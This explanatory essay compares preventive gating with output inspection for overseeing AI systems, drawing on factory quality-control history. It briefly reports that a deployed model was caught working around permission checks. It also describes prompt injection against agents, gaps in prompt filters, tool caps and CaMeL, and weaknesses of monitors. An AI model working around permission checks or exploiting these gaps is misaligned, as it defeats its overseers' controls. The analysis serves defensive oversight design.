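# Preventive gating versus output inspection as strategies for overseeing AI systems

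## What it means to gate a model's output in advance or to inspect it afterwards

An AI system that answers customers or acts for them will sometimes produce something its operator does not want, such as a false statement, a leaked record or a payment to the wrong person. The operator has two broad ways to deal with this. Preventive gating covers every control applied before the model generates an output or takes an action, to prevent bad outputs. Output inspection covers every check of what the model has already produced. An operator can use both, and the debate is mostly about which deserves more effort and trust.

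The choice is older than AI. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers had to decide whether to sort finished goods or fix the process that made them. Accountants draw a similar distinction between preventive and detective controls. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), a rulebook for public managers, gives priority to preventive controls, though an appendix also includes examples of detective ones.

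One example is a bank's support assistant, a chat program that runs on a language model, reads account records and can issue refunds. Pai and Xian (2026) tested a similar system in *FraudBench*. They built a simulated bank with 125 fictional customers, 698 internal policy documents and an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) with 17 tools, some of which change PINs or move money. A simulated caller tried to defraud the bank in 107 scenarios. Four agents, each with one attempt per scenario, withstood between 49% and 65% of the attacks, so the bank's other checks would have to stop the rest.

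### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a customer tells a bank's AI assistant that a shop charged her card twice, and asks for £60 back. The developer has already had two chances to intervene, first when choosing the training data and then when training the model on it. The developer can leave material out of the data so that the model never learns it, and can train the model to decline certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, treats such measures as a first line of defence. It also notes that filtering training data seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. The bank can't do much to prevent bad refunds this way, because an assistant that knows nothing about refunds is useless, but it can keep real customers' records out of the assistant's training data.

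Next, the customer has to log in to get access. A filter then checks her message, the prompt, for signs of manipulation, such as an instruction to ignore the bank's rules. While the model generates its answer piece by piece, an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state, can raise an alarm. Once the response is complete, software scans it for other customers' account numbers. If the model issues a refund, it does so by calling a tool, and the bank has given it no tool that pays out more than £100. The system logs all of this, and staff review the log overnight.

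Commercial toolkits divide the path in much the same way. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a library that adds checks to language models, lists separate "rails" for the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and the final output. Input and output rails are the most common. For tool calls, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds spending caps, trial runs that change nothing, and ways to undo an action.

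| Stage | The bank's check | Does it act before the output exists? | Does it act before harm is done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out customers' records | Yes | Yes |
| Trained model | Train it to refuse questions about other people's accounts | Yes | Yes |
| User access | Log-in | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt | Filter for manipulation | Yes, if the model waits for the result | Yes, if the model waits |
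| Generation | Activation probe | In part: it can cut an answer short | Yes, if the bank has sent nothing yet |
| Response | Scan for other customers' account numbers | No | Yes, if the bank holds the reply back |
| Tool action | No refund tool above £100 | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | Nightly review | No | Only where the bank can undo the action |

### Two questions about timing

The last two columns of the table address different questions, which are often confused. The scan for account numbers is late by the first test, because the model has already written the reply, but early by the second, because the customer has not yet seen it. An inspection like this, which must pass before the output reaches a user or an action runs, is a blocking check. The nightly review is a monitor, which inspects outputs or logs without holding them up. Both are output inspection, but only a blocking check can keep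 an account number from reaching the customer. The objection that inspection comes too late fits monitors well, but it needs further argument to apply to blocking checks.

Human approval is a type of blocking check. In OpenAI's agent software for developers, a sensitive tool call can pause until a person accepts or rejects it. The person inspects a decision the model has already made.

Even a check placed before the agent in a system diagram may finish after the agent has started work. The same OpenAI documentation describes two ways to run a check on the user's prompt. In blocking mode, the agent waits for the result. In parallel mode, the agent starts work while the check runs, which saves time, but the check may not stop anything the agent does in its first second or two.

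### Judging the order, or removing the means

A prompt filter that must finish before the model starts generating is a preventive gate, because it acts before any output exists. It still works by inspection, so it can misjudge a prompt, just as a scan of replies can misjudge a reply. The production engineer Shigeo Shingo used the term "source inspection" for checks on the conditions for good work.

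A filter may also have too little information to judge a request. Pai and Xian include cases in which the same request is safe after one conversation and unsafe after another. For example, a transfer between a customer's own accounts is routine until the caller reveals that the money is somebody else's payroll. A filter that reads only the latest message cannot tell these cases apart.

Taking away the large-refund tool involves no judgement. Without it, the assistant can't pay out £5,000 in one go, however well a caller argues, as long as it has no other way to send the money. It could still make fifty refunds of £100, so the bank also needs a limit on the total. But limits on tools can't stop the assistant from telling a caller that £5,000 is on its way.

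Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a program that compares each tool call with a formally specified policy before the call runs. In one experiment, they let agents read records but not change them. Across five models, the success rate of attacks that came in the prompt itself fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changing a record. In the telecom scenarios, where legitimate tasks rarely required such changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%. Attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply largely escaped the check. In customer service and travel, these attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded episodes, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones.

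So the method suits a power that the assistant seldom needs for honest work. This is a reason for the bank to cap the assistant's refunds at £100 and send larger ones to a human colleague, instead of removing its power to issue them.

### Counting the errors

Any check that involves judgment can flag an acceptable case or miss a bad one. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 refund requests in a week, 20 of them fraudulent, and runs a check with the following results.

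| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocks the request | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Check lets it through | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of bad items that the check lets through, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable items that it blocks, 49 out of 980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad before any check, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Engineers often call misses false negatives and false rejections false positives.

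Operators can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such trade-off, made deliberately. The safeguards use classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful requests and outputs, and send flagged requests to a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic set them to block nearly all biology questions because a miss might be catastrophic, while a false rejection was merely annoying. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. That figure counts all diverted requests, whether rightly diverted or not, so it is not a false rejection rate.

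The base rate has an effect that people tend to underestimate. Of the 65 requests that the bank's check blocked, only 16 were fraudulent, about one in four. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false rejection rate. The share of blocked items that are really bad is then

b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f).

When b is 2%, fraudsters make 25% of the blocked requests. If fraud were ten times rarer and the check equally accurate, they would make 3%, and the other 97% of the blocked requests that staff reviewed would come from honest customers.

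Real base rates can be lower still. Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring caught its model Mythos 5.1 in certain unwanted behaviours, such as working around permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. At a base rate of 0.01%, a check with the bank's error rates would be right in roughly one alarm out of 600. (A count of this kind also leaves out whatever the monitor missed, so the true base rate may be higher.)

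### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, also sort safeguards by timing, but they draw the line elsewhere. Control, such as a hard limit in software, is operational and acts before or during the system's work to prevent failures. Oversight, such as a review of last month's errors, either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It often serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. Red-teaming, the authorised attempt to make a system fail, counts as oversight even before launch, because it only finds faults that some control then has to deal with. Manheim and Homewood conclude that all preventive oversight ultimately depends on control, as when an alarm about odd refunds can prevent losses only if somebody is able to freeze the refunds.

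Manheim and Homewood recognise that blocking checks fit this scheme awkwardly. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector provides oversight from outside the system if "the system" means only the line, but is a working part of the system and provides control if the term covers both. The bank's scan of replies can be described in either way. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management, and ask only that it document how the supervision works and what it is for. Whether a check acts before the output exists would be similarly ambiguous if "output" could mean either the model's draft or the reply the customer receives. Defining "output" as the text or tool call the model generates, whatever software surrounds the model, removes this ambiguity.

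Manheim and Homewood note that banks catch some fraud as it happens and discover other fraud afterwards, in time to reverse the transaction. A nightly review may well save the money on a refund that has not yet cleared, but it cannot undo the disclosure of an account number to a stranger. As a crude score for supervision, they suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the bank's reviewers sample 10% of conversations, recognise 80% of the bad refunds among them and recover the money in half of those cases, they correct 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 4%, of all bad refunds. Reading every conversation would raise that to 40%, the most that increasing coverage alone can achieve.

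### Shielding in reinforcement learning

Researchers defined the two strategies precisely some years before language-model agents became common. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions according to the rewards it receives. This is a poor way to learn when an error can wreck the equipment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore added a "shield", a program computed in advance from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the agent's surroundings.

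The shield comes in two forms. A preemptive shield is a gate that gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A post-posed shield is a blocking check that lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Both forms rely on calculating the set of situations from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, whatever its surroundings do, and both allow exactly the actions that keep the system inside that set. Their guarantees are therefore equally strong. The post-posed form has the practical advantage of working on an agent that has already been trained.

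Their water tank example shows how early such a shield has to intervene. The tank must stay below 100 litres, up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. In the worst case, nothing flows out in that time and the tank gains 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, before the tank has reached its limit.

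Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if, according to its model of the surroundings, that action could lead to a violation. These results require a precise rule and a model that allows for everything the surroundings might do. Both are feasible for a tank with one valve, but a conversation with a bank customer is far harder to describe in such terms.

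The method is still in use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds a preemptive shield and masks unsafe actions at every step of training, and Sankar and colleagues place their tool-call checker in the same tradition. With language models, a shield can interfere considerably with harmless work. In a small experiment in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), with 12 episodes per condition, a shield kept the agent out of the prohibited state every time. But it refused an average of 4.6 tool calls in each harmless episode, where the agent was not going to break the rule, compared with 2.4 in each episode under attack.

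### The positions in dispute

There are four main views on how to use these tools. The first is that developers and operators should prevent bad outputs at their source. The second is that they should inspect what the model produces, for instance with exchange classifiers, which judge a response together with the prompt that led to it. The third is that inspection is chiefly useful as information for correcting the process, and the fourth is that several checks should be combined in the hope that one catches what another misses. Supporters of these views disagree about which failures each check can detect, how many legitimate requests it wrongly refuses, how well it resists people trying to defeat it, and whether it will keep working as models become more capable.

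## Why factories stopped relying on inspection

Many manufacturers came to prefer prevention to inspection decades before anyone had to supervise a language model. Their best-known spokesman was W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose book *Out of the Crisis* (1982) sets out 14 points for managers. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, such ideas formed the basis of lessons for top managers in Japan in 1950. The third point begins, "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." Deming wanted managers to build quality into the product from the start, so that they would no longer need mass inspection.

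*Cease Dependence on Inspection*, a Curious Cat web page on Deming's ideas, describes the practice he was attacking. Companies made their goods, sorted out the defective ones, repaired what they could and scrapped the rest. Deming described this as "you burn the toast, I'll scrape". By the time an inspector finds a defect, the company has already paid to make the product, and the fault in the process that caused the defect is still there.

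Both complaints hold even if the inspectors never make a mistake. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 brackets a day at £10 each, and 5% are bad. Perfect inspectors would keep all 50 bad brackets from the customers, but the factory would still lose £500 a day plus the inspectors' wages, and it would make another 50 bad brackets the next day.

A defect becomes more expensive as more work goes into the item before anyone finds it. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, makes ceramic components from starter pieces called billets. Sandia's *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* (2026) explains that turning a billet into a finished part is expensive, so engineers there are installing scanners to find bad billets before anyone works on them. This saves labour, but it won't stop bad billets from arriving unless somebody also uses the scans to find out what went wrong.

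Deming thought the cause of defects usually lay outside the worker's control. In a passage the Deming Institute quotes, he estimated from experience that 94% of troubles came from the system, which is management's responsibility, and 6% from special causes. He also quoted his friend Lloyd Nelson, who said that a worker has little reason to try if she knows an item will be defective however carefully she works.

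### What Deming still wanted inspectors to do

Deming still wanted factories to do some inspection. UMass Lowell's *J. Edwards Deming's contributions* gives a milder wording of his third point, under which managers should understand that inspection is meant to improve processes and reduce cost. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, explains that inspection data can show when a process has changed or whether an attempted improvement worked. Deming also accepted that a factory may have to inspect every item where safety is at stake, and he had a cost rule for deciding when inspection pays.

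Deming made further exceptions for work that nobody knew how to do without errors. These included integrated circuits and a bank's calculations and other paperwork, as the manufacturing consultant Baudin notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (2012). Baudin adds that customers now expect software to pay a utility bill correctly with no human involved, though they can expect a person to validate an occasional transfer of $300,000 from Russia to the United States. He also observes that car makers never gave up final checks. They still test every engine before assembly, and people still look over the paint. In the 1980s, the main purpose of inspection changed from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning about it.

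Chip makers successfully kept filtering out bad chips. Bob Pease, an engineer at National Semiconductor, defended the practice in Electronic Design's *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?* (1994). The company tested its amplifier chips on the wafer, where 80% to 93% passed, and again after packaging, when another 1% to 3% failed. For one cheap amplifier, about 4 in a million of the packages it shipped were bad. Ten years earlier, the rate for some of the best amplifiers in the industry had been about 800 in a million, and Pease credited the improvement to better tests. He doubted that the company should aim for a process with no failures. Wider spacing on the chip might raise the share of good chips, but fewer would fit on a wafer, so each good one could cost more. For large processors, he thought throwing away more than half could be quite rational.

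This objection to Deming is weaker than Pease believed. Deming had already named integrated circuits as an exception, and Pease's colleagues used their test results to find out what was lowering the yield, which is what Deming wanted inspection for. But Pease shows that a producer can get excellent goods out of a process with many failures, as long as the test is accurate and the failures are cheap enough to discard.

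Accuracy was the harder condition to meet in most factories. Chip makers had automatic testers, which give consistent results if engineers calibrate them properly. Elsewhere the inspector was usually a person with a lamp or a magnifying glass. Baudin complains that Deming's book does not distinguish between automatic testing and human inspection.

### How well people inspect

In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See, a researcher at Sandia, measured human inspection where mistakes could have very serious consequences. See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and wrongly rejected 35% of the good ones.

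The inspectors were experienced. See's slides from an earlier stage of the project, *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), describe a plan to recruit people who had routinely inspected parts for at least a year and train them on the task until they reached 90% accuracy. The parts were small foil tabs from components critical to both detonation and safety. Inspectors spent about a minute on each tab, looking for defects such as creases, tears and contamination. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others. Inspectors can therefore average 85% accuracy overall and still rarely find a particular type of defect.

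At See's two error rates, inspectors checking 1,000 parts, 100 of them defective, would catch 85 of the defective parts and pass 15. They would also reject 315 of the 900 good parts, so the factory would scrap nearly four good parts for every bad one. The share of defective parts would fall from 10% in the original batch to 2.5% among the parts accepted.

See asked inspectors to rate their confidence in each decision so that a second inspector could re-examine the parts the first was unsure about. The full results showed that this was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy, although the 2014 slides had presented the method as promising. A defective part that the first inspector passes with full confidence never reaches the second. Baudin also mentions that each inspector may feel less responsible when others will check the same item.

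*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual inspection error rate at 20% to 30%, a range that goes back to work by Drury and Fox in 1975. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks approach one error in 1,000. The weapons inspectors therefore caught slightly more defects than usual. Their false rejection rate was unusually high, because inspectors generally miss defects much more often than they reject good items. Perhaps people who handle nuclear weapons parts would rather scrap a good part than pass a bad one, though the published summary of the experiment does not settle this.

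Some of the errors come from how managers organise the work. See and colleagues report that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. They say a person should not inspect continuously for more than two hours, and they complain that the engineers who design a product often write its inspection procedure too, assuming that inspectors will make no mistakes. Better training, procedures and equipment reduce the errors but do not eliminate them. Choosing better inspectors is also difficult. In studies of more than 1,000 airport security officers, no test or group of tests that the researchers tried explained more than 4% of the differences in accuracy.

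### Why people miss rare defects

Human inspection gets worse when there is little to find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets and varied how often a target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%.

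The low-prevalence effect matters outside the laboratory because the things people most want to find are often rare. In North American breast cancer screening, three or four women in every 1,000 screened are likely to have a cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

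For a factory, this means that inspectors become less reliable as the process improves. The formula given earlier for the share of blocked items that are really bad treats the miss rate, m, as fixed while the base rate, b, falls, but for human searchers m rises as b falls. Improving the process still leaves the customer much better off. With Wolfe's figures, searchers would let through bad items amounting to 3.5% of the total when half of all items were bad (0.50 × 0.07), and only 0.3% when 1% were bad (0.01 × 0.30). Inspection contributes less to this lower rate, because inspectors now stop 70% of the bad items instead of 93%.

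Researchers have found the effect hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, who had two people search together, made searchers respond more slowly, and mixed common targets in with rare ones. Detection of the rare targets rose only when the researchers inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right. This also raised the number of false alarms.

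Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* offers a different explanation for searches in moving scenes. On this account, an object has to stand out more before people examine it when targets are rare, so the misses do not happen simply because people give up too soon.

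When defects are very rare, looking for them directly no longer makes sense. Colin Drury, one of See's co-authors, gives the example of tightly controlled production lines with about one defect in a million items. Engineers there watch for signs that defects are becoming more likely, such as a shift in a measurement's average, which can appear before inspectors find a defective item.

### Shingo's three kinds of inspection

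Shigeo Shingo, the production engineer who coined the term "source inspection", worked on quality at Toyota. Like Deming, he had a low opinion of sorting finished goods, but he wanted more inspection, done at a different time and for a different reason. Grout and Downs describe his three types of inspection in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*. Judgment inspection sorts finished items into good and bad. Informative inspection uses the results to correct the process. Control charts do this too, but Shingo thought they were too slow. Source inspection checks that the conditions for a good result are in place before work starts.

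In one of Shingo's early examples, workers assembling a device with two push buttons sometimes forgot to put a spring under each button. Shingo had them count out two springs into a small dish before starting each assembly. If a spring is still in the dish at the end, the worker knows that one is missing from the device and puts it in. This is an informative inspection, because the check comes after the work. It costs almost nothing, and the worker who made the mistake learns of it while the device is still on the bench.

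A welding machine at General Motors shows how a source inspection works. The machine welded nuts to sheet metal panels so that parts could be bolted on later in production. It fed the nuts in underneath the panel, where the operator could not see them, and when the feed jammed it ran its cycle without one. Sometimes nobody noticed until the car was welded together and a bolt had nothing to screw into. Engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and ran an insulated wire through it, so that the wire could touch only the nut. The machine now completes its cycle only if current flows through the nut, so it stays idle when the nut is missing.

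The bank could copy either device. Before a chat closes, software could compare the refunds issued in it with the duplicate charges on the account, as the worker looks at the dish. Or the bank could give the assistant the refund tool only when the account record shows two matching charges, which would be closer to the wire in the electrode.

Both devices check every item. Grout and Downs remark that this makes Shingo's name for his system, "zero quality control", a misnomer. He could check everything because each check cost so little. He also wanted the checks close to the work. If the next worker along the line inspects each item, the worker who made a fault learns of it quickly. Workers who check their own output learn even sooner, so they may remember what was different about the faulty item. Shingo preferred source inspection where engineers understood a process well enough to say in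 advance what a good result required, and otherwise relied on checks after each step.

He insisted that all this was meant to improve the process, even when it also sorted out defective items. A check improves the process only if somebody acts on what it finds. A worker who finds a spring in the dish every morning and quietly adds it to the device prevents many defects but doesn't address why the spring keeps being forgotten. Grout and Downs make a similar criticism of Shingo. Shingo blamed users of control charts for correcting faults too slowly, but the will to correct a fault depends on managers and workers, and a factory with excellent error-proofing may lack it too.

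### What error-proofing achieved

John Grout later surveyed such devices for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which hoped that hospitals could borrow them. AHRQ's *Mistake-Proofing the Design of Health Care Processes* (2007) describes a "pick-to-light" system, in which workers fill each order from a wall of bins and a light comes on above every bin that holds a part they need. An infrared beam detects the worker's hand. The light goes out when the worker takes the part, and an alarm sounds if the hand enters the wrong bin. The packing station will not operate until every light is off. Orders with omitted parts fell from 400 per million to 2 per million, and workers were much faster than they had been with paper lists.

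A training centre in Michigan had a similar experience with students with cognitive impairments who assembled fuel filter clamps for the car industry. At first, each student made about 62 clamps an hour, of which between 35% and 70% were acceptable. With a work fixture that made the clamps difficult to assemble wrongly, they made about 167 acceptable clamps an hour, with accuracy close to 100%. These are before-and-after comparisons of single workplaces, and Grout chose them as successes, but the changes are too large to attribute to workers trying harder.

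The report's opening chapter, *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, ranks the devices by how much they leave to the user. The best make the error physically impossible, the next best stop the process, the third give a warning, and the last give a cue that is easy to overlook. Preventing an error is usually better than detecting it. But the chapter notes that designers can only block a wrong action if they know the right one well beforehand. Error-proofing therefore works better against slips, where somebody means to do the right thing but does it wrong, than against decisions to do the wrong thing. A cap on refunds can stop the bank's assistant from adding a zero to £60, but it doesn't help if the assistant misreads the refund policy and confidently pays £60 to someone who is not entitled to it.

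### How error-proofing fails

In January 2002, two women having a routine heart procedure died in the same hospital room after staff mistakenly gave them nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. The hospital's gas regulators had pins to prevent this mistake. Oxygen regulators have pins at 12 and 6 o'clock and nitrous oxide regulators have them at 12 and 7, so neither should fit the other's outlet. One pin on the oxygen regulator had broken off, and the regulator went into the nitrous oxide outlet.

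Nothing had revealed the missing pin. A safeguard that acts only when someone makes a mistake can stay broken for months unnoticed, and the first sign may be the accident it was meant to prevent. AHRQ suggests designing devices so that a failure is harmless. A lorry's air brakes, for example, engage when they lose pressure. If the gas had flowed only when there was pressure on the pins, a broken pin would have stopped the supply, and someone would have investigated. For the bank, this would mean holding replies whenever the software that scans them for account numbers stops running.

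Even an unreliable device can be well worth having. In Grout's example, a human error has a 5% chance of happening and the device fails 1% of the time. An accident needs both, so its probability is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, a hundredth of what it would be without the device. This assumes that the two failures are independent, which the gas accident gives reason to doubt. The view of the outlet was obstructed, and Grout speculates that staff tolerated this, and paid less attention to labels and colours, because they trusted the pins. If trust in the device made people four times as likely to make the error, the probability of an accident would be 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.2%, and the device would have cut the risk only to a twenty-fifth of its original level.

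People also disable safeguards that get in their way. Grout asked manufacturing workers who had table saws at home about the blade guards. Most had removed them, usually because the guards were in the way or did not move smoothly. Grout calls the survey unscientific, and it covers only home workshops, where no supervisor is watching. But the result is consistent with the success of the pick-to-light system, which workers had no reason to evade because it made their job quicker.

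Too many safeguards can make a product unusable. In 1997, a toy company sold a kit for casting small charms from molten metal, with so many interlocks to protect children's fingers that the children could not work out which one had stopped it. Error-proofing can also move the problem to another step. Jet engine makers give each fan blade's mounting a slightly different screw so that a mechanic can't fit a blade in the wrong place, but the machine shop then has to make every screw hole correctly.

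Checking every item instead of a sample produces more false alarms, even if the check is just as accurate. If a check wrongly flags 1% of good items, an inspector who samples 100 good items a day will have about one false alarm to investigate, while a device that checks 10,000 will produce about 100. There may not be enough people to investigate every alarm, and they may stop trying.

### Which findings depend on a human inspector

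Engineers at Sandia are now using software to get around inspectors' tiredness and boredom. Buntz (2026) reports in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* that inspectors there spent up to an hour at a microscope on each part. Process engineer Jesse Adamczyk said manual inspection in industry is usually about 80% effective because "people get tired". The new system compares small patches of each image with learned patterns and marks any that look unusual. Its developers aim to detect more than 99% of defects and cut inspection time to minutes.

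The low-prevalence effect, as Wolfe measured it, should not affect a classifier with a fixed threshold. If the classifier misses 7% of fraudulent requests when half of all requests are fraudulent, it will also miss 7% when 1% are, provided the frauds are of the same kinds. But rarity still causes difficulty because developers need examples to train and test the software. Some defects at Sandia appear in one part in a thousand or fewer, so the engineers make defective parts themselves, sometimes by hitting a part with a hammer. A bank can likewise stage familiar kinds of fraud, but it will have trouble staging kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

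The same human weaknesses affect people who supervise the software. See and colleagues warn that automation turns an active inspector into a passive monitor, whose attention is likely to drift further. Adamczyk expects operators at Sandia to catch any defects that the AI misses, but research on rare targets suggests that this will be difficult. If 1% of parts are defective and the software flags 99% of those, only about one in 10,000 of the unflagged parts is bad. Sandia's software shows the most suspicious images first, so operators see many real defects at the top of the list. Further down, defects will be rare, and people are most likely to miss defects when they are rare.

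Deming's complaint that inspection leaves the causes of defects in place applies to any inspector, human or not. A classifier that blocks a reply containing someone else's account number leaves the assistant just as likely to write another one. Whether his complaint about cost applies depends on the product. Discarding a finished ceramic part wastes a lot of work, but the bank can discard and replace a draft reply at very little cost. In that respect, the bank is more like Pease's chip makers than a car factory.

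Error-proofing can fail in AI systems much as it does in factories. A filter can stop working without anyone noticing, just as a pin can break unnoticed, and staff who trust the filter may check less carefully themselves. Models, like people, can also get around safeguards. Anthropic's monitoring has occasionally caught one of its own models working around permission checks.

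## The case for preventing bad outputs at their source

Some advocates of prevention apply Deming's argument to AI almost unchanged. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a 2026 essay on the European Commission's Futurium website, argues that a company which depends on inspection has already accepted that it will produce defects, and can only ask how many will get past the inspectors. On this view, AI developers are repeating the old factories' mistake, because red-teaming, evaluations and output classifiers do not act where the bad behaviour forms.

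One argument for prevention is that relying on inspection to catch faults is more dangerous with AI than with other engineered products. An aircraft takes about a decade to go from finished design to commercial service, but an AI system can reach hundreds of millions of users within months, which leaves little time for repairs. Those users send prompts that the developers never imagined, so tests before release cover a tiny fraction of what the model will face. Faults are also harder to diagnose, because an engineer can see a cracked weld, but even a model's developers can't read most of the internal state behind a bad answer.

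The essay also promotes a product, ATLAS, which the author's team is developing to stabilise a model's internal state during training and correct it while the model runs. The essay includes no test results for ATLAS. Its history is also selective, and its main example from aviation is Boeing's 737 MAX. A reader replied in April 2026 that aviation has also produced very safe systems through careful design, redundancy and certification, and that high-stakes industries tend to develop several layers of safety.

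The argument does not depend on the product, but parts of it are weaker than they look. The point about scale works against red-teaming, which can only sample what users might do, but less well against a blocking check, which can read every reply. The author also counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as inspection. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The ratings come after the answers, but the training changes what the model writes next, so the method is closer to fixing the process than to sorting its outputs. The part of ATLAS that detects trouble while the model runs is also a check.

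Better evidence for prevention comes from methods that other people have built and tested. These methods act on what a model knows, what outside text can make it do, how the surrounding software behaves, and who may use the model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology stays ignorant of it. The paper focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Developers can't put output filters on other people's computers, and earlier attempts to make such models resist retraining usually failed within a few hundred updates to the model's parameters.

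The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). A two-stage filter selected the training documents. Software first searched each document for terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were included without further checks. A small classifier then sorted the rest into risky documents and ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

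To measure what the models knew, the team used a multiple-choice test on fairly harmless biology that is related to weapons. Such tests are easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model saw no list of options to compare. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

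The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid that suppression, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

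O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little. They think good training text would be harder to get, since the test and datasets they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that somebody supplies. In the study, filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the abstract was in the prompt. An assistant with a search tool could therefore look up some of what its developer left out of the training data, though a person with the same tool could find it too. Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when attackers both retrained the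 model and supplied the text.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove, while a willingness to insult people or help with a crime requires no precise knowledge. Their own experiments were limited to small models that had not been trained as chatbots.

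### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The bank's assistant also reads text that strangers wrote, such as a shop's emailed receipt. An attacker can hide an instruction in that text and hope the model will follow it, which is called indirect prompt injection. Training the model to ignore such instructions, or filtering them out, works only if the model or the filter recognises the attack. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not depend on recognising the attack.

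*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the design divides the work between two language models. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to refund the amount shown on a receipt in her inbox. The privileged model sees her request and a description of the available tools, but never the receipt. It writes a short program to fetch the receipt, extract the amount and issue the refund. The quarantined model reads the receipt and returns the amount, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the bank's policies before each tool call.

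If the receipt contains a hidden instruction to change the customer's address, the address stays the same however persuasive the instruction is, because the program has no step for changing an address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may influence which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

The text can still corrupt the data. A hidden line might cause the quarantined model to report £95 instead of £60, and the program would then refund £95 unless the bank had a policy against refunding more than the original charge. CaMeL also does not protect the bank from a customer who lies, because the privileged model takes the customer's message as its instructions. The callers in Pai and Xian's simulated bank attacked it by lying. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a weakness in the language the programs use, a restricted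 form of Python with some features that make it hard to guarantee in advance where information will flow.

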